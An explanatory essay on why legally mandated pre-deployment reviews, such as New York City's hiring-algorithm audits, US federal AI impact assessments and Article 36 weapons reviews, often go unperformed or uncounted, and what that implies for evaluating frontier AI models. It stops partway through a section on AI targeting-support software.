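# Why mandated pre-deployment reviews go unperformed and what that predicts for AI evaluations

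## What a mandated review before deployment is and how skipped ones are counted

A pre-deployment review is an assessment that a law requires before a product, project, weapon, trial or AI system goes into use. Examples are the clinical evidence that a drug maker submits before selling a medicine and the environmental study that precedes a dam. The reason for requiring such reviews is fairly uncontroversial. People can deal with a danger more cheaply and thoroughly if they find it before deployment, as *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues from the history of medicine and aviation.

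Whether a mandated review takes place depends greatly on the field. In July 2023 New York City began requiring employers that use hiring algorithms to commission a yearly bias audit and post it online. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that a research team with 155 Cornell University students searched for audits from 391 employers that autumn and found that 18 had posted one. By contrast, almost no new prescription drug is sold openly in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some unapproved drugs remain on the market, but the FDA describes them as "mostly older products" in *Questions and Answers on the Unapproved Drug Compliance Policy Guide (CPG)*.

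Fear probably explains part of the difference, since drug companies have more to lose from the FDA than New York employers have from City Hall. But the two duties also differ in who decides whether they apply, what a company can do without having met them, and how easily anyone else can check.

### The working parts of a review

A review counts as skipped only if it was compulsory. The White House finished a framework for testing advanced AI models in August 2026, but the framework is voluntary, so a company that declines the tests has not skipped a mandated review. The administration had not published the framework when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

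Where the law requires a review, somebody must first decide whether a given case is covered. A regulator, a court or the party that would have to do the work may make this coverage decision. In New York, the employer makes it. An organisation that has concluded that the law does not apply to it will not commission the review, file anything or expect a fine.

The next part is the blocking step, a later step that someone else controls and that cannot go ahead until the review is done. The strictest version is what *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, calls approval regulation. Under it, a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has reviewed experiments on it and given explicit approval. Control by someone else matters because executives who want to ship can waive a company's internal rule that nothing ships until the safety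 team has signed off, even if that rule has worked well for years.

Visibility is the degree to which people outside the organisation can tell whether the review took place. The public may be able to read the whole review or only learn that it exists, a government office may receive it in confidence, or nobody outside the organisation may know anything about it.

Sanctions influence behaviour through the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught and sanctioned multiplied by the size of the sanction. If one violator in a hundred is fined $500,000, the expected penalty is $5,000, so a firm that considers only money will skip a review that costs $50,000 and delays a launch by a month. Firms also care about their reputation and about lawsuits, and many obey the law out of habit, so this calculation is a guide to the pressure on a firm but cannot predict what any particular firm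 will do.

Finally, reviews differ in their power to change the decision. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug. New York's law requires employers to publish how their software treats different groups, but an employer whose audit shows that the software treats one group badly can keep using it without violating the law.

### Four ways a review can fail

In the simplest kind of failure, an organisation goes ahead without doing a required review. Most people picture this when they hear that a law goes unenforced, and it is the main target of fines.

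A review can also come late, as when the study of a river arrives when the dam is half built. Governments sometimes remedy the missing review with retroactive approval, which is permission granted after the activity has begun. A count of finished reviews includes late ones, so an analyst needs the date of the review and the date the activity started for every case to identify them.

An organisation can also avoid a review by describing its product or project in a way that exempts it. Sometimes the description is correct, and legislatures write exemptions on purpose. A firm may even have removed the danger when it changed its product to escape the review. Skipping the review is a failure when the hazard is the one the legislature had in mind and only the description has changed.

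The last kind is the token review, which someone completes on paper but could not have changed the decision, for example because the contract was already signed or the law attaches no consequence to any result. Token reviews are the hardest to count because their files look much like those of real reviews. Telling them apart takes evidence about the decision itself, such as how often reviews in that field have led to a change of plan, or whether the organisation had committed itself before the reviewers finished.

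These failures overlap. A late review is often a token one, because the money has already been spent. An outsider also can't distinguish a review that an organisation illegally skipped from one it rightly thought unnecessary, because neither leaves a document.

### The denominator problem

The natural measure of how well such a law works is uptake, the share of cases owing a review in which the responsible party carried it out in time:

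uptake = reviews done in time ÷ cases that owed a review

To calculate the denominator, an analyst first needs a list of everything that might fall under the duty. For American medicines, that list is the FDA's National Drug Code Directory. As the FDA explains in *Unapproved Drugs*, the directory contains the marketed drugs that companies have listed with the agency, approved or not, so anyone can compare it with the list of approvals. The comparison would miss a drug that a company kept off both lists, which is why the claim above was about drugs *openly* on sale. New York has no reliable figures on which employers use hiring algorithms, and the city did not set up a central repository for the audits.

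The analyst also needs to know which entries on the list required a review. In New York, only the employer knows how it uses its software, and the law lets the employer judge whether that use is covered. When the research team wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them. Some or all of them may have been right. *Null Compliance* uses the term in its title for a missing review that outsiders cannot classify as a violation, because the law may not have covered the case. The term describes what the public knows, since the employer has in fact either complied or not.

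The numerator is also unreliable, because outsiders see only the reviews that are published, not all those performed. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that they had clients who paid for an audit of a system the law covered and then declined to post it. So 18 out of 391 is a rate of disclosure, and the rate of performance could be a good deal higher. Cautious firms also sometimes publish reviews they did not owe, which inflates the count. One New York employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer to the effect that the law did not cover its tool.

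An invented example shows how much the choice of denominator can change the result. Suppose a city has 100 employers and a law like New York's. Twenty of the employers use a hiring algorithm, and the other 80 read applications by hand. Five of the twenty have posted an audit. Those five are very large. Algorithms in the city score 10,000 people a year, and 9,000 of those people applied to these five employers.

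| What the analyst counts | With a posted audit | Total | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Employers that use an algorithm | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Applicants whom an algorithm scores | 9,000 | 10,000 | 90% |

Each of these can be defended. An analyst with no inside information can only use the 100. A lawyer would use the 20, since nobody else was required to do a review. And because the law is meant to protect applicants, it is reasonable to ask how many of them it reaches. A newspaper could report that the law had failed and the mayor could reply that it covered nearly everyone, and both would have their facts right.

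If ten more of the twenty employers had the audit done but did not post it, fifteen of the twenty, or 75%, would have performed the review, yet no number in the table would change. Counting only the employers that concede they are covered gives an even worse denominator. In the invented city, these may well be the same five that posted audits, which would make uptake 100% almost by construction.

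A low published rate is weak evidence of lawbreaking when organisations decide for themselves what the mandate covers, but it would be strong evidence if a register specified who must complete which reviews and the reviews were public.

### Frontier models, evaluations, frameworks and internal deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and several laws define it by the amount of computation used to train it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers know how much computation they used, but outsiders mostly have to estimate it. Apparently for this reason, the legislature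 told the state's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year and to prefer definitions that outside parties can verify. SB 53 does not set up a register of the developers it covers. New York State's equivalent, the RAISE Act, does require registration (Kwon and Casper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026).

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The capabilities that worry developers most are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. To test for the first of these, evaluators may put expert-written questions to the model or run an uplift trial, which measures how much the model helps novices with a task. For testing a model's tendencies, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of test cases, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers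 try to provoke bad behaviour. Developers run many of these evaluations themselves. Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about how mature the science is and how independent the evaluators are. Even an evaluation completed on time can miss something important, because people put general-purpose models to uses that nobody planned for and the same input can produce different outputs. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want monitoring after release to accompany any test before it.

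A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which evaluations it runs and which results require safeguards or delay. Companies began publishing these voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that helped invent the idea. Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting a deployment, and nine specified when or how often evaluations should happen. SB 53 now obliges large developers to write such a framework, publish it and comply with it. Unusually, the regulated company writes much of the rule it must follow, and it can revise that rule later. METR's index of *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's framework went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.3 in May, and later to version 3.4. *Evaluating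 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that an outsider often could not determine whether the company had kept them. A developer that adopted every best practice then in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. These models may write the company's code, run experiments or help design the next model, and Kwon and Casper point out that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* found it unclear whether companies assessed internal models as they do released ones. At least one company, OpenAI, now lists monitoring of internal deployment among its methods. The denominator problem is worst for these models,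 because there is public evidence of released models but regulators have no independent way to learn which internal ones exist. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

In SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, and the public report on the model's risk assessments is due by then. A developer can therefore use a model on its own systems for weeks before testing it, publish the results on release day, and still meet the legal deadline.

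## Who decides whether a review is due: hiring-algorithm audits and US federal AI assessments

New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool in the city unless someone has audited it for bias and the employer has notified applicants, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guide from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers a tool, and no official has to approve anything before they start using it. Employers read the law as excluding much of what a layperson would call a hiring algorithm.

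### What the audit contains and which tools need one

The auditor must be independent, with no financial stake in the employer or the tool. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects and divides it by the share for the most-selected group to get the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must post a summary of the results. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum and does not require testing for bias by age or disability.

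The law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, knew of no product that fully replaces human judgment in hiring, so in practice coverage depends on what "substantially assist" means. DCWP settled that in rules it issued in April 2023. Under those rules a tool substantially assists a decision in any of these situations:

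- the employer relies on the tool's output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- the employer lets the output overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds.

Suppose two employers rent the same résumé-scoring program. The first gives the score a weight of 40% and the interview and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30% and the interview and references 35% each, so it doesn't need one, even though the program may put the same applicants at the bottom of both lists. An employer can also become exempt by changing the weights slightly or, if nobody ever wrote the weights down, by describing its hiring process differently.

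Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024, and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt. The auditors they interviewed had to help clients work out whether they needed an audit. The definition also leaves out models whose weights a person sets by hand, so a formula that someone wrote to discriminate on purpose can fall outside the law.

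### Looking for the audits from outside

The Cornell study described above, *Null Compliance*, is still the best attempt to find out what employers did. The researchers drew their 391 employers at random from a list of 511, mainly companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. For two weeks in the autumn of 2023, the 155 students searched as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They recorded anything that might be an audit or a notice to applicants, and the researchers then removed the many documents that were neither. The researchers also emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed, and found two more audits that way.

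Besides the 18 audits, the team found 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising New York jobs at the time, 14 had posted an audit, which is again about 5%, so including employers with no business in the city does not explain the low figures. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the rate among warehouses or supermarkets could be quite different.

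*Null Compliance* lists seven situations that look the same to a student with a web browser. They differ a good deal in law:

| Why an outsider finds no audit or notice | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
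| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had the audit done and kept the results private | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends its notices to applicants by email or post | No, as far as the notice goes |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Perhaps, since the summary must be conspicuous |

The researchers classed all seven as null compliance.

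Most of the replies to the researchers' emails denied that the law applied, which suggests that the third row describes many employers. Some employers also seem to have misread the test. Several of the pages that students mistook for notices were statements that the company did not use automated tools, or did not rely on them *solely*. Not relying solely on a tool doesn't exempt an employer, because a score can be one factor among five and still carry the most weight.

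The ratios in the published audits point to the fifth row. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, have ratios below 0.8. Employers probably looked at their results before deciding whether to post them, which would also explain the unposted audits that auditors described. It is possible, but seems less likely, that the sampled employers had unusually fair software. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas and taken it down before the study began, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

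An employer that posts a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination under federal law. It can avoid creating that evidence, and save the cost of the audit, by deciding that it is exempt. The three-part test is vague enough that a careful lawyer can often reach that conclusion in good faith.

One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs because of the law, though it still used them elsewhere. If the law's aim was to shield New Yorkers from unaudited software, it succeeded in this case without producing an audit, and that success would not show up in a count of posted audits.

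### What the enforcers checked

Violations cost between $500 and $1,500 per day, though the law doesn't specify whether one violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In June 2025 its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law. Mayuga also said the agency had not received a significant number of complaints, and promised to continue "an education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

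In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the agency's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of those calls never reached DCWP. In one call, the operator advised the caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The Comptroller counted only two complaints about hiring tools received by DCWP over the two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

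Better call routing would help somewhat, but rejected applicants usually can't tell whether software scored their application, let alone whether the score outweighed the interview. Enforcement by complaint therefore depends on people who usually don't know the facts that determine whether the law applies.

The Comptroller's best-known finding concerns 32 companies. DCWP had reviewed them and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 had published an audit, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits. DCWP had taken the names from lists of employers with audits online, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of those audits,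 the independence of the auditors, the data and the posting. The comparison therefore shows that DCWP checked poorly, but it provides little evidence about the much larger group of employers that had posted nothing.

*Null Compliance* and the Comptroller disagree about whether the agency could have investigated that group. *Null Compliance* interprets the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. The state's auditors also showed that an agency might start looking for employers and vendors that the law might cover in federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

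DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had mostly looked at companies that had already come forward. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Those recommendations were the most likely to reach employers that had wrongly declared themselves exempt.

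The agency has since become much more aggressive in general. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's commissioner, Samuel Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC. In March 2026 he told the Council that the agency had carried out 1,230 investigations in the previous year, and cited a $38.9 million settlement with Starbucks under the city's law on work schedules (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). His testimony in May added further cases and an authorised staff of 561, the largest in the agency's history. Neither statement mentions any action under Local Law 144. As of early December 2026, no fine under that law seems to have been publicly reported, although the city may have resolved cases quietly.

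The Starbucks settlement suggests that a staff shortage is not the whole explanation. A barista knows when a manager changes a shift at short notice and can complain. Enforcement may change for hiring tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring software. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and a Council member has proposed an AI oversight office inside DCWP.

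### Federal agencies and "high-impact" AI

The US government also lets its agencies classify their own AI systems, but it makes them publish a list of those systems. The current rules are in the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), signed on April 3, 2025. Under it, agencies are to adopt AI faster and apply minimum practices to "high-impact" systems, meaning those that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, and a way for people to appeal. If an agency can't properly reduce a system's risk, it must stop using the system.

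Agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to put the practices in place. They can lawfully avoid them in two ways. An agency can determine that a system is not high-impact, even if the memorandum lists its purpose as presumed high-impact. Or the agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, after concluding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. This officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, as the memorandum requires agencies to appoint one "to champion their agency's AI goals". An officer may do both jobs conscientiously, but no one outside the agency has to consent to a waiver.

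The coverage test closely resembles New York's. Under the Biden administration, agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The Trump administration changed this to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for an outcome. An official who considers a risk score before deciding has arguably let it influence the decision without making it the principal basis. As with the résumé score, coverage depends on how much people rely on the output, which an outsider can't tell from examining the software.

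Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared the inventories that agencies published under the two tests. Agencies flagged 351 uses in 2024, or 16.5% of the total, and 445 in 2025, or 12.3% of more than 3,600. The smaller share doesn't by itself show that agencies were avoiding the label, since many of the new uses were for routine office work. The 2025 inventory also contains 110 uses that the memorandum presumed to be high-impact but agencies declared were not.

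Brookings made a more informative comparison by matching over 1,000 individual uses across the two inventories by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. The downgraded systems included machine-learning tools that triage threats at FBI field offices and support investigations. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Eight uses gained the label for the first time, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

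The 32 downgrades came in the run-up to the April 2026 deadline, so agencies may have wanted to avoid it, or they may have just applied the new, narrower definition as written. The inventories don't show which. Of the 351 uses flagged in 2024, only about 207 appear in the matched set. The other 144 or so may have ended, changed names or changed status, and many agencies don't give their systems the permanent identification numbers needed to trace them.

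For more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation, agencies accepted the label but left out some of the required information about how they were managing the risk. Some may have run a test without recording it, and Brookings notes that some offices were unsure what to report and in how much detail. Agencies also compiled the inventory before the deadline, so those with unfinished assessments may still have had time to complete them. The figure counts any use with at least one gap, including a system with a thorough test but no entry about appeals.

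The government gave a much more favorable account in December 2024, when it claimed that over 80% of impact assessments were complete. Both percentages can be right because they measure different things. The December figure counts a single document under the old rules, while the other counts uses with a gap anywhere in a longer set of answers under the new rules. Still, a completion rate that an agency reports about itself is weaker evidence than a published assessment, because outsiders cannot check what "complete" meant.

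The inventory also includes only the AI that agencies report. It leaves out AI that the Department of Government Efficiency deployed, and the memorandum doesn't apply to AI that is part of a national security system. City & State (2026) reported that a state audit had faulted New York City for a similar reliance on its agencies to self-report the AI they use.

### Should the operator classify its own system?

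There is a reasonable case for leaving the coverage decision with the organisation that uses the system. The people in an office know best whether a score outweighs an interview there. DCWP had 409 employees for all of its work in May 2026, too few to observe every hiring meeting in the city. A regulator that doesn't know how a tool is used might adopt a broad rule, which would also cover software that books interviews or sorts applications by date. If every entry in the federal inventory had required an assessment, agencies would have had to prepare about eight times as many, mostly for back-office tools. Self-classification is also common in other regulated fields, so New York's approach was not unusual.

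The federal record lends this some support. About 85% of the matched systems kept their label after the definition narrowed, whereas one would expect far more to lose it if agencies used their discretion mainly to avoid reviews. There were four downgrades for every upgrade, but a narrower definition would lead even honest agencies to downgrade more systems than they upgraded.

The high-impact label may have lasted partly because it imposed so little burden. Most systems operating under it lacked some of the required information. In New York, an employer that accepts that the law covers it has to pay an auditor and publish figures that a plaintiff's lawyer can use. Self-classification should therefore be less reliable there, and the limited evidence suggests it is, but nobody has yet checked a random sample of employers that say they are exempt. Such a check would be the fairest test of the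 argument. If most of those employers were right, the 5% figure would be much less alarming.

Exempting trivial tools is reasonable, but not all the exemptions that operators have claimed are for trivial tools. Software that helps decide which threats the FBI looks at first can do harm by ranking an urgent report too low, even if an agent makes the final decision and the software is never the principal basis for that decision.

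Operators also know less than the argument assumes. Most New York employers rent their hiring software from vendors, who train and maintain the models. An employer knows how it uses the scores but often has no access to the data and code behind them, and the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had great difficulty getting data from vendors or employers. The employer does know how much weight it gives the score. It could report that weight to the city and let an official decide whether it triggers an audit, but Local Law 144 doesn't require it to report the weight to anyone.

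## Reviews done in secret with no supervisor: the legal review of new weapons

Armed forces also decide for themselves whether a new weapon needs a legal review, and they usually keep the review secret. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined it to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Poison gas is unlawful in all circumstances, but an inaccurate rocket may be lawful against a tank column in the desert and unlawful against one in a town, so reviewers should set conditions on its use.

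More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. Most of them probably have no mechanism for reviewing weapons, according to Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* (2021).

### What Article 36 requires and what it leaves out

The duty covers weapons, the "means" of warfare (equipment such as targeting sensors) and its "methods" (ways of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing). It applies from the time a state begins to study or develop a weapon, and also when a state buys or adopts one. A country that designs its own missile should therefore start its review years earlier than a country that buys the finished missile. The duty applies again if a state modifies a weapon after the first review, according to *Legal Review of New Weapons* (2021), a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

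Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, such as those on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. If none does, they apply general rules, asking whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific military target and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering or severe and lasting damage to the environment.

Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure, require states to publish anything or name a body that collects the results. The ICRC interprets it as requiring at least a permanent procedure that applies to every arms purchase. But Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that an ad hoc committee, a single official or even a commander in the field can do the review, provided the reviewer knows enough law. No international office receives even a confidential list of the weapons a state has reviewed, whereas California at least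 receives summaries of AI developers' internal risk assessments.

### From purchase plan to legal opinion in Britain

Britain set up formal reviews when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), the reviewers are military lawyers from the navy, army and air force who work in a ministry think tank outside the three services' chains of command.

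When the ministry plans a new weapon, such as a missile, the team assigns one lawyer to follow the project. The three main reviews take place when the ministry commits money to developing the capability, when it commits to a particular product, and when the finished weapon enters service. The procurement team must give the lawyer the relevant documents, including results from live firing and computer modelling. The lawyer drafts an opinion and lists these documents in footnotes, so that later readers can see which facts it depends on. The procurement team then checks the draft to make sure the lawyer has understood the technology. A second lawyer reviews the opinion, and both lawyers sign it. The opinion may limit how the forces use the weapon, and any later change in the weapon's use or capability triggers a further review.

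When a battlefield need is urgent, the lawyers can give their opinion orally and write it up afterwards. They also write "non-reviews", which record why some equipment, such as a radio, did not need a review. Non-reviews partly solve the problem of null compliance, because an inspector with access to the files could tell a considered exemption from an oversight. But the files contain classified material, so usually only insiders can check.

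The ministry did not explain who prevails if procurement officials want a weapon that the lawyers consider unlawful. Governments differ on this, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) questionnaire reported in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017). New Zealand's forces may not acquire a weapon that fails its review. Belgium's commission only advises the chief of defence, who usually follows the advice. In the Netherlands, the minister's decision binds the armed forces, and nearly every approval comes with conditions. When Dutch reviewers are heading towards a refusal, they warn the service that requested the weapon so that it can withdraw the request. A count of formal refusals would therefore understate how often the Dutch reviewers stop a purchase.

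### How many states review their weapons

In 2005, when the Protocol had 166 parties, a lawyer who had reviewed weapons for some 30 years counted nine states with formal, full-time programmes. In 2006 the ICRC also reported nine, all of which had confirmed to it that they had a national mechanism. Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 compendium described nine too, but it wasn't meant as a complete count, and it included New Zealand and Switzerland in place of Australia and France, which were on the ICRC's list. So the repeated figure doesn't show that nothing changed in those twelve years.

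The best recent count is Jevglevskaja's, which found at least twenty states that had a review process or had officially claimed to have one.

| Evidence that the state reviews weapons | States |
|---|---|
| Confirmed to the ICRC by 2006 | Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Interviews with the reviewing officials | Austria, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland |
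| Statements in talks on unexploded munitions | Argentina, Denmark, Mexico |
| Statements in talks on autonomous weapons | Finland, Israel, Italy, Russia |

The last two rows are the weakest evidence, since a diplomat can assure a conference that the government complies and the other delegates can't check. The count is a minimum because some states may review weapons without telling anyone. Later changes have been small. Rain Liivoja, a law professor, reports in the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* (2024) that Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures and France has issued new instructions. Of those three, only Estonia was not already on the list. Buchan's 2026 article gives a figure of fewer than 20, but that figure comes from a 2019 article. The report of an expert meeting in Sydney in April 2024, quoted at length in barnoldlaw's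 *Weapons* (2024), described the practice as "far from universal".

Two of the twenty, Israel and the United States, have not joined the Protocol. The other 18 are about 10% of the 174 states that had joined when Jevglevskaja wrote.

This 10%, like the other figures, counts states with a known review procedure, but Article 36 requires a review of each new weapon. A state may skip reviews despite having a procedure, or ask a ministry lawyer before signing a contract even though it has no procedure. Outsiders can't calculate the share of new weapons that are reviewed, because they have no full list of new weapons or of reviews. Sweden's reviewers, for instance, were handling two or three projects a year in 2017, which might be every weapon project in Sweden or a small fraction of them.

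Counting every state equally may also mislead, as it did with the employers in the invented city. The twenty states include Britain, France, Russia and the United States, which design a large share of the world's weapons, so the share of new weapons that a lawyer has looked at could be well above 10%.

### Why most states have no known procedure

Secrecy protects a government that skips its reviews, because neither its own citizens nor other states can tell that no review was done. Buchan adds that secrecy makes the rigour of reviews uneven and leads people to doubt that states do them at all. But secrecy doesn't stop a government that wants to review its weapons. The Netherlands set up its review commission in 1978 and did not publish its opinions until about four decades later. A government can also disclose that it has a review procedure without revealing anything about a weapon, so a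 government that has never mentioned a procedure, even in talks where other states were describing theirs, probably doesn't have one.

Cost and missing expertise explain the lack of reviews better for some weapons than for others. SIPRI (2015) warned that assessing weapons with autonomous features takes significant technical and financial resources. For a rifle or a shell the cost seems modest, since Britain's reviewing team was small and the reviewers can usually rely on tests that the manufacturer or the procurement team has to run anyway. Cost may well deter the poorest states, but it can't be the whole explanation, because New Zealand has a procedure and Saudi Arabia, which spends far more on weapons, is not on the list of twenty.

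Many states import most of their weapons, and some may rely on the seller's legal review. Jevglevskaja raises this possibility, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is. Relying on the seller would save work, but it can produce the wrong answer because states have different legal obligations. New Zealand has joined the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions. The United States has not, and its defence department regarded them as legitimate weapons when it answered SIPRI's questionnaire. An American lawyer could correctly approve a cluster bomb that New Zealand is forbidden to use. Because of such differences, Britain does its own review even when the seller has done one. The Dutch commission will give weight to a foreign government's assessment if that government explains its reasoning, but it never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful. A buyer of American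 weapons may not see the review it relies on, because the United States classifies its records and releases only some information with an export.

States also disagree about what the duty covers. Britain excludes nuclear weapons, and Germany applies the duty only to conventional ones. The US Navy's definition of a weapon excludes the ships and aircraft that launch weapons. The Dutch commission works without strict definitions and considers anything intended to cause harm. These differences can explain why a state with a procedure fails to review a particular item, but not why a state would have no procedure at all, since no plausible definition excludes every new gun and bomb.

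The last proposed cause is that a state can expect almost no penalty for omitting a review. Article 36 sets no penalty and assigns nobody to look for violations. A state may have to answer for using an unlawful weapon, but that is a separate violation, which may come years later or never.

This is probably the main reason the total is so low, but it can't explain why Belgium reviews its weapons and other states don't, since none of them faces a penalty. Domestic rules may account for part of that difference. The Swiss defence ministry can't give final approval to a purchase without confirmation that the weapon is lawful. Norwegian officials who send a purchase to their ministry for approval must include documents showing that someone has assessed its legality, unless the item obviously falls outside Article 36. Such rules give an official who is waiting for the paperwork a reason to ask for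 the review. But a government that cares enough to adopt them might have reviewed its weapons anyway, and with only about twenty known cases it is hard to tell whether the rules or the government's existing concern led to the reviews.

### Does the duty bind states outside the Protocol?

When Jevglevskaja wrote, 22 states had not joined the treaty, including India, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States. Some lawyers argue that these states must review their weapons anyway under customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

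Buchan gives arguments for and against treating the Article 36 duty as customary law. International courts have sometimes treated very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom, and governments accepted a duty to review weapons as early as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. On the other hand, most members of the Protocol probably don't do what Article 36 requires. The behaviour of states outside the treaty also matters a great deal, and Israel and the United States are the only such states known to review weapons. The American policy dates from 1974, before the Protocol existed, and the US government has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel has called legal reviews the best way for a state to make sure its weapons are lawful, but hasn't said that custom requires them.

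Some legal authorities take a middle position and believe that customary international law contains a narrower duty, as the Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* explains. Jevglevskaja and the US government think there is too little evidence for one. Buchan and the ICRC instead derive a duty from the obligation in the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for the laws of war. Buchan reasons that a state can't meet that obligation without checking a weapon before its forces receive it. Under this duty, the state wouldn't have to start its review while engineers were still studying the idea, and it would have to consider only the laws of war, not human rights or environmental treaties.

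The dispute matters for India and Pakistan, but it hardly changes the share of states with a known procedure. If the duty binds everyone, that share is 20 of 196, still about 10%. But each member that ignores Article 36 makes it a little harder to argue that custom imposes the same duty on non-members.

### AI tools and software updates

An autonomous drone that selects and attacks targets is plainly a weapon, but it is less clear how to treat decision-support software, which helps people choose what to attack. Buchan gives three examples from Israel's war with Hamas. Lavender combines data to mark suspected members of armed groups as potential targets, Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. In each case, human officers make the final decision.

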